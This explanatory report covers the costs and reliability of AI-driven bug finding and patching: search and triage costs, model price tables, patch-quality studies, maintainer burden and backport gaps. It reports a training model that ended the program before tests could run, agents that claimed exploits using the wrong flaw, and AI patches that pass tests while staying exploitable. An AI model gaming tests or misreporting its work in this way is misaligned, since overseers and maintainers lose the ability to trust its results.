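### Five kinds of cost

Pesoli and colleagues add up the cost of a bug-finding campaign in five parts:

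total cost = search + validation + impact + fix + review.

*Search* is the cost of generating candidates. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and have separate prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes:

search = runs × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price) + tools.

The tools include the computers that build and run the program. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, so a run that read 3 million and wrote 200,000 would have cost $20.

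*Validation* means reproducing each candidate and removing duplicates. Its cost is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours per candidate and the hourly wage. The costs of the other three parts are calculated the same way, but only for confirmed vulnerabilities. *Impact* means showing what an attacker could do with the flaw, *fix* means preparing a patch and tests, and *review* means the recipient prioritising, reviewing and releasing the change.

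If *N* is the number of candidates, *p* the share that prove to be vulnerabilities and *e* the share of those that an attacker could exploit, then

cost per validated finding = (search + validation) / (*N* × *p*),

cost per finding with proven impact = (search + validation + impact) / (*N* × *p* × *e*),

cost per accepted fix = (search + validation + fix + review) / (*N* × *p*).

The hypothetical campaign below produces 100 candidate bugs, of which 20 are vulnerabilities and 10 of those are exploitable. The search costs $2,000, and everyone earns $100 an hour. Validating each candidate takes one hour. Each vulnerability then needs three hours of impact assessment, four hours of fixing and five hours of review.

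| Costs included | Total | Divided by | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | $2,000 | 100 candidates | $20 |
| Search and validation | $12,000 | 20 vulnerabilities | $600 |
| Search, validation and impact | $18,000 | 10 exploitable vulnerabilities | $1,800 |
| Search, validation, fix and review | $30,000 | 20 accepted fixes | $1,500 |

If the AI were free, the cost of a fix would fall only from $1,500 to $1,400. Halving the precision to 10% would raise the cost to $2,100. The formula optimistically assumes that every confirmed vulnerability gets fixed. If the project spent the same $30,000 but released only 12 fixes, each would cost $2,500.

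### The $50 run

The best-known cost figure comes from Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 runs in which agents looked for a vulnerability, each starting from a different file where possible. The worst flaw they found was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced "several dozen" other findings.

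Pesoli and colleagues divide the $20,000 among all the findings, though some people took it as the cost of the one flaw. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, each finding cost at most $417 to $833. That excludes the cost of having people check the findings, some of which may not be vulnerabilities. If one in five was, as with the 112 reports that Anthropic sent Mozilla, the computing cost per vulnerability would be at most about $2,100 to $4,200. Help Net Security similarly puts the cost of finding a vulnerability worth acting on at a few thousand dollars.

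The particular run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. That figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run to pay for. If a run has a chance *r* of finding a certain flaw, a searcher should expect (1 − *r*) / *r* failed runs before the first success, so

expected cost = cost of the successful run + cost of a failed run × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

At about $20 for each failed run, one success in 1,000 runs costs roughly $20,000 in failures, plus $50 for the successful run. If each run has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw, 1,000 runs would still miss it 37% of the time. Some of the failed runs found other bugs, so the average cost over the whole campaign is a fairer measure than either $50 or $20,000.

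### When checking costs more than searching

Checking candidate bugs can cost more than finding them, as Pesoli and colleagues illustrate with the 112 Firefox reports. If an expert needs half an hour to two hours per report and costs $100 to $250 an hour, checking them all costs $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities Mozilla accepted. Anthropic didn't publish what the search cost, so Pesoli and colleagues assume $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 per vulnerability.

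These amounts are all estimates. Mozilla's engineers may have worked near the fast end of the range, because every report came with a small test case. Their time also produced more than the 22 vulnerabilities, since they went on to fix most of the other 90 bugs.

In a more extreme case that has spread widely, an AI scan cost $315 and left a company with $128,000 in triage costs. Stenberg quoted the case in an October talk, and it comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*. The company used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to scan a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. After seven hours, the scan had produced 3,560 findings, 1,000 of which the model rated high severity.

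Contrast estimated the $128,000 by assuming that each of the 3,560 findings would take half an hour to check at $72 an hour. It didn't time anyone or check every finding. On the same assumptions, checking only the 1,000 high-severity findings would cost $36,000. Contrast looked closely at two "critical" findings from the scan and both were false alarms, but it didn't publish what share of all the findings were real, and the cost of a real bug depends on that share. Search and checking together come to about $36 per finding, so a real vulnerability would cost $361 if one finding in ten were real and $3,609 if one in a hundred were.

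Contrast also ran three scanners on a smaller program of 50,000 lines. The table adds its assumed $36 of checking per finding.

| Scanner | Findings | Model fees | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with simple instructions | 36 | $3 | $1,296 | $1,299 |
| Several specialised agents | 8 | $50 | $288 | $338 |
| Claude Security | 19 | $236 | $684 | $920 |

The scanner with the lowest fees had the highest total cost. It also missed the two findings that Contrast considered the clearest real vulnerabilities, and the other two scanners caught both. Paying more for the search was good value here.

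Contrast draws the opposite conclusion, that better AI merely moves the cost from people to computing. It bases this on an estimate that the specialised agents would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in fees on the large application. That is 24 to 59 times the $1,800 that results from scaling up the small program's $50 by lines of code. Contrast says costs grow faster than the code does, but it never ran the full scan. It also sells a rival approach, which monitors programs while they run.

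### How long a report takes

The usual figure for checking a report, two to eight hours, comes from Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation. It seems to have first appeared on 10 March 2026 in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, where Robinson says a report becomes a burden "if" it takes a maintainer two to eight hours of unplanned time. Open Source For You's *AI-Generated Threats Push Open Source Security To Breaking Point* reports that he stated the figure at the KubeCon Europe conference as an estimate for security issues, without the "if". Techzine applies the figure only to unstructured AI-written text and says maintainers can process well-formatted reports "in hours". None of the three articles mentions a measurement.

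Some other estimates are lower and some are higher. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) says that even a report of a low-impact flaw may take hours to days, which matches Stenberg's experience at curl. The last column of the table converts each estimate to dollars at $100 an hour.

| Estimate by | Time per report | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast Security | 30 minutes | assumption | $50 |
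| Elastic | 30–60 minutes | the company's own bounty programme | $50–$100 |
| Pesoli and colleagues | 30 minutes to 2 hours | assumption | $50–$200 |
| Robinson | 2–8 hours | remarks to the press and at a conference | $200–$800 |
| Stenberg | hours to days | experience with curl | $200–$1,600, if that means 2 to 16 hours |

The pilot by GitHub and Microsoft comes closest to a timed study. Its seven researchers spent about two days on each of six projects and produced 99 checked reports. Each report took about one hour of work if one researcher handled each project, or about seven hours if all seven worked on every project, including the time spent discarding thousands of raw findings.

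Some of the differences are real. Elastic's engineers know their own product and see only reports that have passed HackerOne's automatic filter. Many of those reports describe intended behaviour, which an experienced person recognises quickly. An open-source maintainer may have to figure out how unfamiliar code works, test several versions and settings, and discuss the result with the team.

Robinson's range would raise the cost of checking the Firefox reports to $22,400–$224,000. For curl, where 15–16% of reports earlier in 2026 were confirmed vulnerabilities, it implies 13 to 52 hours of checking per confirmed vulnerability. Some of that checking also uncovers bugs that aren't vulnerabilities, which maintainers may want to fix anyway.

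AI can reduce these hours. Elastic pays $0.50 to $1.15 in model and computing costs for its AI system to analyse a report, plus $0.80 to $4.90 if the system tries to reproduce the flaw. The average total is about $2. Engineers still check the results, which Elastic hopes will take only minutes per report, but it hasn't published how much time the system saves.

Contrast had less success. It asked Claude to recheck 523 of its own findings, and Claude confirmed 1.1% and left 73% for further analysis. A panel of models from three companies confirmed 14.9%, but security engineers then judged half of those to be false.

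### Prices across models in 2026

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that the competing systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. By late 2026, researchers could compare costs across hundreds of discovered flaws.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, gave seven models the same 12 components from the core of Windows 11. The agents had the compiled programs and tools for inspecting them, but no source code or hints about where to look. Each agent could write up to 3 million tokens per component and had to prove each bug with a test that crashed Windows. After an automatic replay on fresh machines, an AI judge examined the evidence and removed duplicates. People corrected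 a few of its verdicts.

"Serious" bugs in the table could let an attacker run code through the network or a disk image, or gain higher privileges. The last column adds the cost of two hours of checking per report at a hypothetical $100 an hour.

| Model | Reports | Unique bugs | Model fees | Fees per unique bug | Fees per serious bug | Fees and checking per unique bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
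| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24 | 19 | $208 | $11 | $23 | $264 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 4 | $92 | $23 | $92 | $373 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 138 | 116 | $4,318 | $37 | $180 | $275 |
| Grok 4.7 | 42 | 25 | $4,120 | $165 | $824 | $501 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 15 | $2,478 | $165 | $1,239 | $592 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65 | 56 | $9,788 | $175 | $544 | $407 |
| GLM 5.3 | 26 | 13 | $5,020 | $386 | $1,004 | $786 |

On fees alone, a bug from Sol costs more than three times as much as one from DeepSeek. With checking included, the two cost almost the same, and Sol found six times as many. The last column overstates the cost for models with low precision, because the automatic replay exposed nearly all the invalid reports before anyone would have spent two hours on them. The code-scanning company Semgrep calls cost per true positive a "north star" in *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol Against GPT-5.5 for AI Code Security*,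 where the older GPT-5.6 Luna stood out. But a tool can also score well on that measure by finding a few easy bugs and stopping. For example, GPT-6 Luna found four bugs cheaply but missed nearly everything Sol found.

The averages also don't show how the cost per bug changes during a search. Grok found 18 bugs in its first million tokens per component, six in the second and one in the third. If its spending was equal across the three, the cost per bug rose from $76 to $229 to $1,373. Checking also became more expensive, since the last bug came with 11 other reports that added nothing new. Sol found 51, 22 and 43 bugs over the same three stages, so it was still worth running when the budget ended. A searcher deciding whether to continue should compare the cost of the next bug, rather than the average cost, with other uses of the money.

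These prices are also low because they leave out the cost of the judge, the test machines and some model use that the agents didn't record. Microsoft didn't confirm the bugs, and 70 of the 248 in the table could only crash the machine. Across all their experiments, Kim and colleagues spent $53,500 on fees and found 146 distinct bugs that still worked on a Windows version from nine months later. This stricter count gives a higher price of $366 per bug. The $53,500 includes many repeat runs of Sol, which probably found some of the same bugs again.

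OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 was much larger. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), it cost $1,213,430 in model fees. Agents chose the 7% of the code that ordinary users could reach and that mattered for security, listed possible bugs, reproduced them and built exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The same bill gives four different prices:

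| Result | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 2,308 | $526 |
| Reproduced bugs | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits for full control | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities with such an exploit | 948 | $1,280 |

The last price is higher than most of the Windows prices, but it covers more, including proof of impact and a draft patch. Proof of impact alone was expensive earlier in the year. Anthropic spent about $4,000 trying to exploit Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 and got two crude exploits.

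The Linux search also shows that checking doesn't always cost more than searching. At $100 an hour, Robinson's two to eight hours would add $200 to $800 to the cost of each of the 948 vulnerabilities, less than OpenAI had already spent per vulnerability. That spending covered work by agents that people would otherwise have done, but OpenAI still needed human reviewers. In an early run the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, and reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one assigned. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers, and the $1.2 million doesn't include their time.

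OpenAI valued the 948 exploits at $18.9 million to $66.3 million by multiplying their number by the $20,000 and $70,000 that two hacking contests have paid for a single exploit. Those contests paid for exploits that were scarce, and they would be unlikely to pay as much for the 948th. Pesoli and colleagues keep cost and price separate for this reason.

### Failed runs and known bugs

Many tests use known bugs because this makes it easy to tell whether an agent has succeeded. Such a replay leaves out much of the search. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave four agents the same ten tasks from CyberGym, a collection of known flaws in open-source programs. They told each agent where the program reads its input but not what the flaw was. A run succeeded if the agent crashed the program within two hours.

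| Agent | Model | Successes in ten tasks | Total fees | Fees per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | $8.58 | $0.86 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 8 | $21.43 | $2.68 |
| EnIGMA | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $21.06 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 | $49.34 | $9.87 |

Three of the agents used the same model, so the elevenfold difference between OpenCode and Cybench probably comes mostly from the harness. Cybench and EnIGMA cut off older parts of their history, which may have made them repeat work. Lu and Chen also tried four ways to save money, for 200 runs in all. Of these, 67 failed, and in 38 of the failures the agent never saw a test result. Fees per success include the fees for failed runs.

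Even Cybench's $9.87 is less than the cheapest model's price per bug in Windows. The programs and models differ, but the Windows agents also had to search components without being told that they contained a bug. The OpenBSD flaw allows a more direct comparison. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the researcher Stanislav Fort showed that small models often recognise the same bugs when given only the faulty function, according to *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026). Semgrep then gave several models the whole files containing the OpenBSD flaw and one in FreeBSD, a related system, and none of them found either flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Recognising a bug in one function may cost cents, but finding it also means paying to read all the functions without it and to dismiss the false alarms they produce.

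People can do part of the search unpaid. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on flaws he had already found in ksmbd, the Linux kernel's file-sharing server. The model also found a new one. Its fees don't include Heelan's own work auditing ksmbd, which had narrowed the search from the whole kernel to one component.

Pesoli and colleagues suggest measuring the time to the first useful finding, starting from an unguided search. Kim and colleagues' data allow this for Sol. In components where Sol found anything, it wrote a median of 160,000 tokens before its first new bug, or about $19 at its average rate of spending. Without a disassembler, a tool that turns a compiled program into a readable form, the median was 651,000 tokens, or about $78. Half of the searches without a disassembler found nothing, and the median excludes them. Reporting the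 share of searches that succeed within a given budget would include them.

A failed search can be expensive. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test that used a flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses, that was not yet public. One autonomous agent worked for almost 12 hours, used 60 million tokens and missed the flaw. A model running on the tester's own computer found it every time, because its harness made it go through the code file by file.

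### Who pays

The searcher pays for the computing, but the maintainer spends hours handling the report. Pesoli and colleagues point out that a company can budget for those hours, while many open-source maintainers do the work unpaid. Stenberg adds that AI reports rarely include fixes, so maintainers usually have to write the patch as well.

A searcher who skips validation shifts that work to maintainers. In a hypothetical case, a searcher has 100 candidates, of which 20 are vulnerabilities, and a maintainer needs four hours to check each report. If the searcher sends everything, the maintainer spends 400 hours. If the searcher first spends an hour on each candidate and sends only the 20 real ones and five false ones, the maintainer spends 100 hours. Validation cuts their combined time from 400 hours to 200, but the searcher now spends 100 hours instead of none. A searcher who mainly wants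 to submit many reports has little reason to do that. GitHub requires a working proof of concept, which shifts some of the work back to the searcher.

Some AI companies now pay for checking and fixing bugs as well as finding them. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, researchers check the findings, prepare or improve patches and help test them for projects such as curl, Python and Go, work that maintainers would otherwise do. The projects also get credits for OpenAI's models, but these are less useful to a maintainer who is short of time, because someone still has to review the models' output.

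Pesoli and colleagues also propose counting accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, which can show whether such help works. In the invented case, leaving aside the time to write the patches, the maintainer gets five fixes for every 100 hours of checking if the searcher sends every candidate, and 20 if the searcher checks them first. The search costs the same in model fees either way, so a price based on those fees doesn't reflect the difference.

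## Whether the patches hold

A count of accepted fixes can include patches that leave the flaw open. This is a serious problem, because a public patch points attackers to the flaw even if it doesn't fix it.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent repairing a program that built a system command from a user's input, which let an attacker add commands. The agent limited the input's length and renamed some variables, but the program still ran the command built from that input. The patch passed the available tests because they used only harmless input.

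### Five tests of a patch

| Test | How to check it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | build it | the patch may do nothing useful |
| The known trigger no longer works | rerun the exploit or the input that caused the crash | a slightly different input may still work |
| The project's own tests pass | run them | they may never try hostile input |
| The root cause is gone and normal behaviour is intact | have an expert review the patch and try new attacks | the expert may miss something |
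| Every supported version has the fix | inspect each release | users may not have installed it |

A patch can pass some of these tests and fail others. For instance, deleting a faulty feature stops every attack on it but breaks the program for people who use that feature. Researchers mostly rely on the first three tests because computers can run them cheaply. The fourth usually takes expert judgment.

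### Patches that pass the tests but stay exploitable

Al-Maamari (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail*, asked a Gemini model to repair 64 real vulnerabilities in Java programs, five times each. The paper names the model as Gemini 2.0 Flash in one place and Gemini 3.0 Flash in another. The prompt contained the code and the type of flaw, and the model got no feedback on its attempts. One attempt timed out, and the other 319 turned out as follows:

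| Compiles | Stops the exploit | Passes the project's tests | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 79 (24.8%) |
| yes | no | yes | 33 (10.3%) |
| yes | yes | no | 1 (0.3%) |
| yes | no | no | 164 (51.4%) |
| no | – | – | 42 (13.2%) |

The 33 patches in the second row are the most dangerous, because a maintainer who relied on the project's tests would have accepted them. They make up 29% of the 112 patches that passed those tests, but they were still exploitable. Rerunning the exploit would have caught all 33. About three-quarters of the 164 patches in the fourth row still passed roughly 97% or more of the tests, so they left the program mostly working, but they didn't fix the flaw.

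The model's success depended heavily on the type of flaw. It fixed infinite loops in 45% of attempts, but none of its 40 patches for faulty input checks worked, although nearly all compiled. The correct stopping condition for a loop is often visible in the code, whereas a correct input check depends on what the program is supposed to accept. Patches for permission flaws were the most misleading, since 35% passed the project's tests but left the code exploitable.

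Al-Maamari argues that retrying is unlikely to help because almost no patch came close to full marks. But half the marks are for stopping the exploit and are all or nothing, so on that half a patch one line away from working scores the same as one that is far from working. An experiment on the Linux kernel suggests that retrying can help. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) let GPT-4o try up to three times, and before each retry gave it a summary of what had gone wrong. It stopped 34 crashes on the first attempt, 8 more on the second and 12 more on the third.

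Bai and colleagues looked for bad patches in the output of seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. Out of 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 "silent failures", in which the code passed its functional checks but had a security flaw. The agent had left out a necessary protection in nearly half of these, introduced a new flaw in 31%, and used protection that was too weak in the rest. Only 65 of the 150 tasks were repairs of real vulnerabilities, though. In the others, the agent had to write a secure version of a short insecure example.

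The true number of silent failures could be higher than 170, because Bai and colleagues checked by hand only the code that automatic tools had flagged. It could also be lower, because they estimated exploitability from patterns in the code and didn't run attacks. They report that the AI reviewers in some of the systems didn't catch the confirmed failures. This is weak evidence of how good the reviewers were, because a flaw that a reviewer caught and the agent then fixed would not be among the 170.

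### Patches that only stop the crash

Shehada and colleagues tested models on 143 memory bugs that Google's automated fuzzing found in the Linux kernel. They gave each model the crash report and the earlier code change that introduced the bug. They tested each patch by running the crashing input on 26 virtual machines for ten minutes. A single machine could miss a failed patch because about a third of the inputs cause a crash only some of the time. An earlier system was reported to fix 5.38% of its bugs when tested on a single machine, but its rate fell to 1.4% in the stricter test.

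| Model | Crashes stopped, out of 143 | Model fees per bug |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31 (22%) | $0.08 |
| GPT-4o, up to three attempts | 54 (38%) | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, one attempt | 46 (32%) | $0.73 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, one attempt | 62 (43%) | $0.18 |

The researchers then compared 31 of GPT-4o's crash-stopping patches with the kernel developers' own fixes. Ten followed the same logic and were plausibly correct. Seven changed the right functions but missed the root cause. The other 14 (45%) were wrong because they prevented the crash but had little in common with the real fix. A patch can stop a crash without fixing the bug by, for example, making a function return early, just before it reaches the faulty line.

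A sample of 31 is small, so the true share of wrong patches could be between about 30% and 60%. Some of the 14 might be valid repairs that look different from the developers' version. But CrashFixer, a more elaborate repair system that used Gemini 2.5 Pro, reported a similar share, 52%. Nobody checked GPT-5 Thinking's patches by hand. If they were no better than GPT-4o's, about 20 of its 62 would be plausibly correct, or 14% of all bugs.

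This also casts doubt on the Java results. Al-Maamari counts a patch as correct if it stops the known exploit and passes the project's tests, and nobody compared the 79 successes with the human fixes. The real share of correct patches may therefore be below 24.8%. Retrying adds to the risk, since each new attempt is another chance for a bad patch to pass a weak test.

Attacking the same flaw in several ways can replace some of the expert's work. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with 60 freelance developers, who will see one set of tests while they work. The researchers will then run hidden tests that try different exploits. A patch that passes the visible functional tests but fails any security test will count as a "fake fix".

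So far they have published only a pilot, in which eight PhD students each repaired two flaws with GPT-4o-mini and two without it. Eight of the 16 AI-assisted patches were secure, compared with seven of the 16 written without it. Both fake fixes came from students working without AI. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the fake fixes show that people write bad patches too. An AI system's error rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate for people working on the same flaws, which the Java and kernel studies don't report.

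### What newer models change

The percentages in these studies are a poor guide to what the best current agents can do. The models are old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024, and GPT-5 Thinking in 2025. Several of the experiments also gave the model only one prompt and one attempt, whereas a modern agent can run the program to test its patch and try again if it fails.

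The tests' weakness is more likely to carry over, because a test that includes no hostile input will pass a bad patch no matter who wrote it. A stronger model may even be better at passing a test without solving the problem. Biolo and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which a model in training, told to make all the tests pass, learned to end the program before the tests could run.

High scores on security benchmarks don't establish that patches hold, because many of these benchmarks measure something else. Microsoft's MDASH scored 95.95% on CyberGym in July, but CyberGym tests whether a system can reproduce a known flaw and doesn't check any patches, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026).

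Newer models have been good but far from perfect at reviewing other people's code. GitHub tested GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on 219 proposed changes to open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). With a budget of $3 per review, the two together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs, and the best single-model setup caught 61.3%. The changes weren't specifically security patches, so the rate for those could differ. Still, a maintainer who relied on both models to check a patch would have to expect them to miss some serious mistakes.

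Some commercial tools now run several of the tests automatically. GitHub's Agentic Autofix writes patches for flaws that GitHub's scanners find, then reruns those scanners and the project's own tests on each patch, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix and the question of who owns a bad AI patch* (2026). These checks would probably have caught the patch that only limited the input's length, because an ordinary scanner flagged it. They would be less useful for flaws that the scanners don't recognise.

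### The Microsoft and GitHub pilot

The pilot by Microsoft and GitHub gave maintainers fixes along with reports. It covered six projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All six already had support from a GitHub fund for open-source security.

MDASH produced 9,791 raw findings, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates, and automatic triage shortened the list further. The Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out a fix for each flaw they confirmed, 商傳媒 reports. The maintainers privately received 99 reports, each with a proposed fix. By 15 November they had fixed 55 of the flaws, or 56%.

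Only 1% of the raw findings became reports, but the rest were not necessarily false. Many were duplicates, and the researchers may have missed some real flaws because they spent only about two days on each project. The filtering spared maintainers a lot of reading. An ImageMagick maintainer says it takes half an hour to an hour to understand one report, and at that rate 9,791 reports would have taken 4,900 to 9,800 hours.

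Wolf and Cochran present the pilot as a sign that maintainers need fixes, not more reports. The result is encouraging, but the pilot had no comparison group, so maintainers might have repaired just as many flaws if they had received the same 99 reports without proposed fixes. Each project got only about 16 reports on average, and people had already checked them all. The count of 55 also combines repairs that used the proposed fix with any that maintainers wrote themselves.

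GitHub's Security Lab is a better comparison for the pilot's 56% than Anthropic, which had a known patch for 12% of its reports in November. Anthropic sent out about 50 times as many reports as the pilot, most of them without an outside check, while the lab's researchers also check every report by hand and help the maintainer write and test the fix. The lab says that 95% of its reports lead to a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* (2026). The pilot's figure may be lower only because its maintainers needed more time. The lab also credits clear proofs of concept and a named person who answers questions, among other things, so its figure can't isolate the effect of the patches either.

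In GitHub's one figure with a baseline, customers using an earlier version of Autofix, which only suggested patches, cleared their backlog of security alerts at four times the rate of people working without it. If that comparison is sound, ready-made patches help a lot. But the customers were companies handling alerts about their own code, and those that adopted the tool may already have been more determined to clear their backlogs. GitHub also sells the product, and a closed alert doesn't prove the patch was correct.

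Maintainers disagree about how useful a patch is. A Netty maintainer in the pilot said that fixing vulnerabilities, not finding them, was now the hard part. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, has asked people who find bugs with AI to "create a patch too", Help Net Security reported in May. But Stenberg's team at curl usually spends longer assessing a report than fixing the flaw, so a patch would save little time unless it also helped with the assessment. A bad patch could introduce a vulnerability, as the change that Claude suggested in November would have done.

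A randomised trial could settle much of this. The organisers would confirm a set of flaws, prepare a patch for each, and withhold half of the patches at random within each project. They would then compare the two groups on how many flaws maintainers fixed, how long maintainers spent on each, and how many fixes held. With 99 reports, the trial would reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more in the share of flaws fixed. Detecting a rise from 40% to 56% would take roughly 300 reports.

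### Fixed in development but not in the release

Many projects maintain several versions of a program, with developers doing most of their work on a main version and making only important fixes to released ones. To protect people who use a released version, a maintainer has to copy the fix from the main version into it, which is called backporting. In an interview by Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Nisimi, who works at Orca Security, uses the term "backport gap" for a fix that is in the main version but missing from the latest release.

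Nisimi scans public code for these gaps and says his results number "in the thousands". The change to the main version often cites the security advisory it addresses, so he found the most serious gaps easily, and attackers can run the same search.

"Thousands" is hard to interpret without knowing how many fixes Nisimi examined. Some of the gaps may also be harmless. For example, a released version doesn't need a fix for a flaw that a developer introduced after the release. The number is best read as a count of possible problems, although Nisimi says it includes serious flaws in well-known projects.

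Bressers suggests that maintainers might forget to copy a fix or not realise that it concerns security. Nisimi says they usually know, and blames their procedures. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so much of the work is manual. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic copy, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails. Small teams tend to put new features ahead of this work.

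Of the pilot's 55 fixes, 41 had not reached an official release by 15 November. Many of those may arrive in the next release, but a backport gap can last until the project stops supporting the older version. Overwork could lengthen both delays. Linux networking developers, who have called themselves "completely overwhelmed" by AI-driven reports and patches, increasingly leave fixes for the next kernel version, according to NewsBreak's *Amid All The AI Generated Patches & Bug Reports*.

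Curl avoids much of this problem by keeping its interfaces stable, so that users can always move to the newest release. Other projects can't always do that. Programs that contain their own copy of a library also need a separate update. According to Hacktron's *Advisories*, this was the case with a critical flaw in libheif, a library that reads image files. When another libheif flaw affected the forum software Discourse, its developers listed patched releases in four separate version lines.

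AI may help close these gaps. Bressers says searching for them used to be very hard and is now very easy. A project could run the search each time it fixes a vulnerability, before attackers do.

### Measuring whether fixes last

Four measures would show whether patches hold. None of them is enough alone, because each can look good for the wrong reasons.

*Acceptance without major change* is the share of proposed patches that maintainers adopt with only small edits, such as new names, comments or extra tests. A change to the fix's logic counts as major. The share indicates how much work the patches save. In an earlier study that Biolo and colleagues cite, 17 professional developers tried a tool based partly on GPT-4, and only 25% of its fixes were useful without significant problems. Maintainers with long queues may approve patches too readily, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that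 the patches are good.

*Reopening within 90 days* is the share of fixes for which someone shows, within 90 days of release, that the original flaw is still exploitable. New flaws of the same kind elsewhere in the code belong in a separate count. Only fixes at least 90 days old should count, since newer ones have had less time to fail. A fix released on 15 November 2026 would not count until 13 February 2027.

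This rate can mislead small projects. Even if none of the pilot's 55 fixes had to be reopened, the true rate could be as high as about 5%. A low rate may also mean that nobody tried to break the patches. Projects could guard against this by attacking a random sample of their fixes in new ways, as Biolo and colleagues plan to do with their hidden tests.

*Regressions per 100 security fixes* measures how often a fix breaks something that used to work. The rate matters more as the number of fixes grows. At two regressions per 100 fixes, Mozilla would have had about one regression every two months at its usual 2025 pace, but about eight in April 2026, with 423 fixes.

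*Share of supported versions fixed* is the number of supported versions that have received the fix, divided by the number that contained the flaw. Hacktron lists a flaw in GitHub Enterprise Server that GitHub fixed in five version lines, from 3.17 to 3.21. Versions from 3.22 onwards don't count because they never had the flaw. If those five were all the affected versions that GitHub still supports, the share is 100%. If GitHub had fixed only the newest two, it would be 40%. Weighting each version by its number of users would improve the measure, because most users may be on an old version.

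An evaluator can correct a count of fixes for both reopening and version coverage. Suppose a project accepts 100 security fixes in a year and four of them don't work. The other 96 are available, on average, in versions that 75% of users run. The project has the equivalent of 96 × 0.75 = 72 fully available fixes, before allowing for users who haven't installed them. This calculation leaves out regressions, which can reduce installation later because a company that has had trouble with one update has good reason to test the next one for longer.

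## Whether the same bugs keep being found

Ten reports of a fault in the same part of a program may be about one flaw or ten different ones. Maintainers have to check every report either way. But repeated finds also help estimate how likely attackers are to find a flaw that defenders already know about, and how many flaws nobody has found yet.

### Four kinds of repeat

| Event | What it suggests | What defenders can do |
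|---|---|---|
| Two searchers independently find the same unpatched flaw (rediscovery) | an attacker could find it too | fix it sooner |
| Someone reports a flaw that the project has already fixed | the searcher scanned old code or held on to the finding for too long | check that every supported version has the fix |
| A flaw of the same kind as a patched one turns up elsewhere (a variant) | the fix dealt with one case of a wider mistake | look for the other cases, or change the design |
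| A later change brings back a patched flaw | no test covered it | add a test |

A flaw that returns after being fixed is the easiest of these to prevent. Stenberg says that when curl's developers fixed the bug that let curl accept the wrong website certificate, they added tests for that exact case.

One searcher can also find the same flaw in several separate runs. These repeats account for the largest published count of duplicates in 2026, but they aren't rediscovery, which requires two independent searchers.

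### The debate before AI

Researchers began measuring rediscovery because of an argument that looking for flaws might do more harm than good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, pointed out in 2004 that a flaw does no damage while nobody knows about it. A published patch tells attackers about the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. In his model, disclosing a flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

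*p* × (*S* + *A*) > *A*,

where *p* is the chance that an attacker would find the flaw independently, *S* the cost of secret attacks before publication and *A* the cost of attacks after it. If *p* is 40%, secret attacks would have to cost more than 1.5 times as much as the later ones to justify disclosure. If *p* is 90%, they need to cost only a ninth as much.

AI probably raises *p*, because attackers can run the same models as defenders. But it also helps attackers turn patches into exploits, which raises *A*. So the formula doesn't show whether AI has made disclosure more worthwhile.

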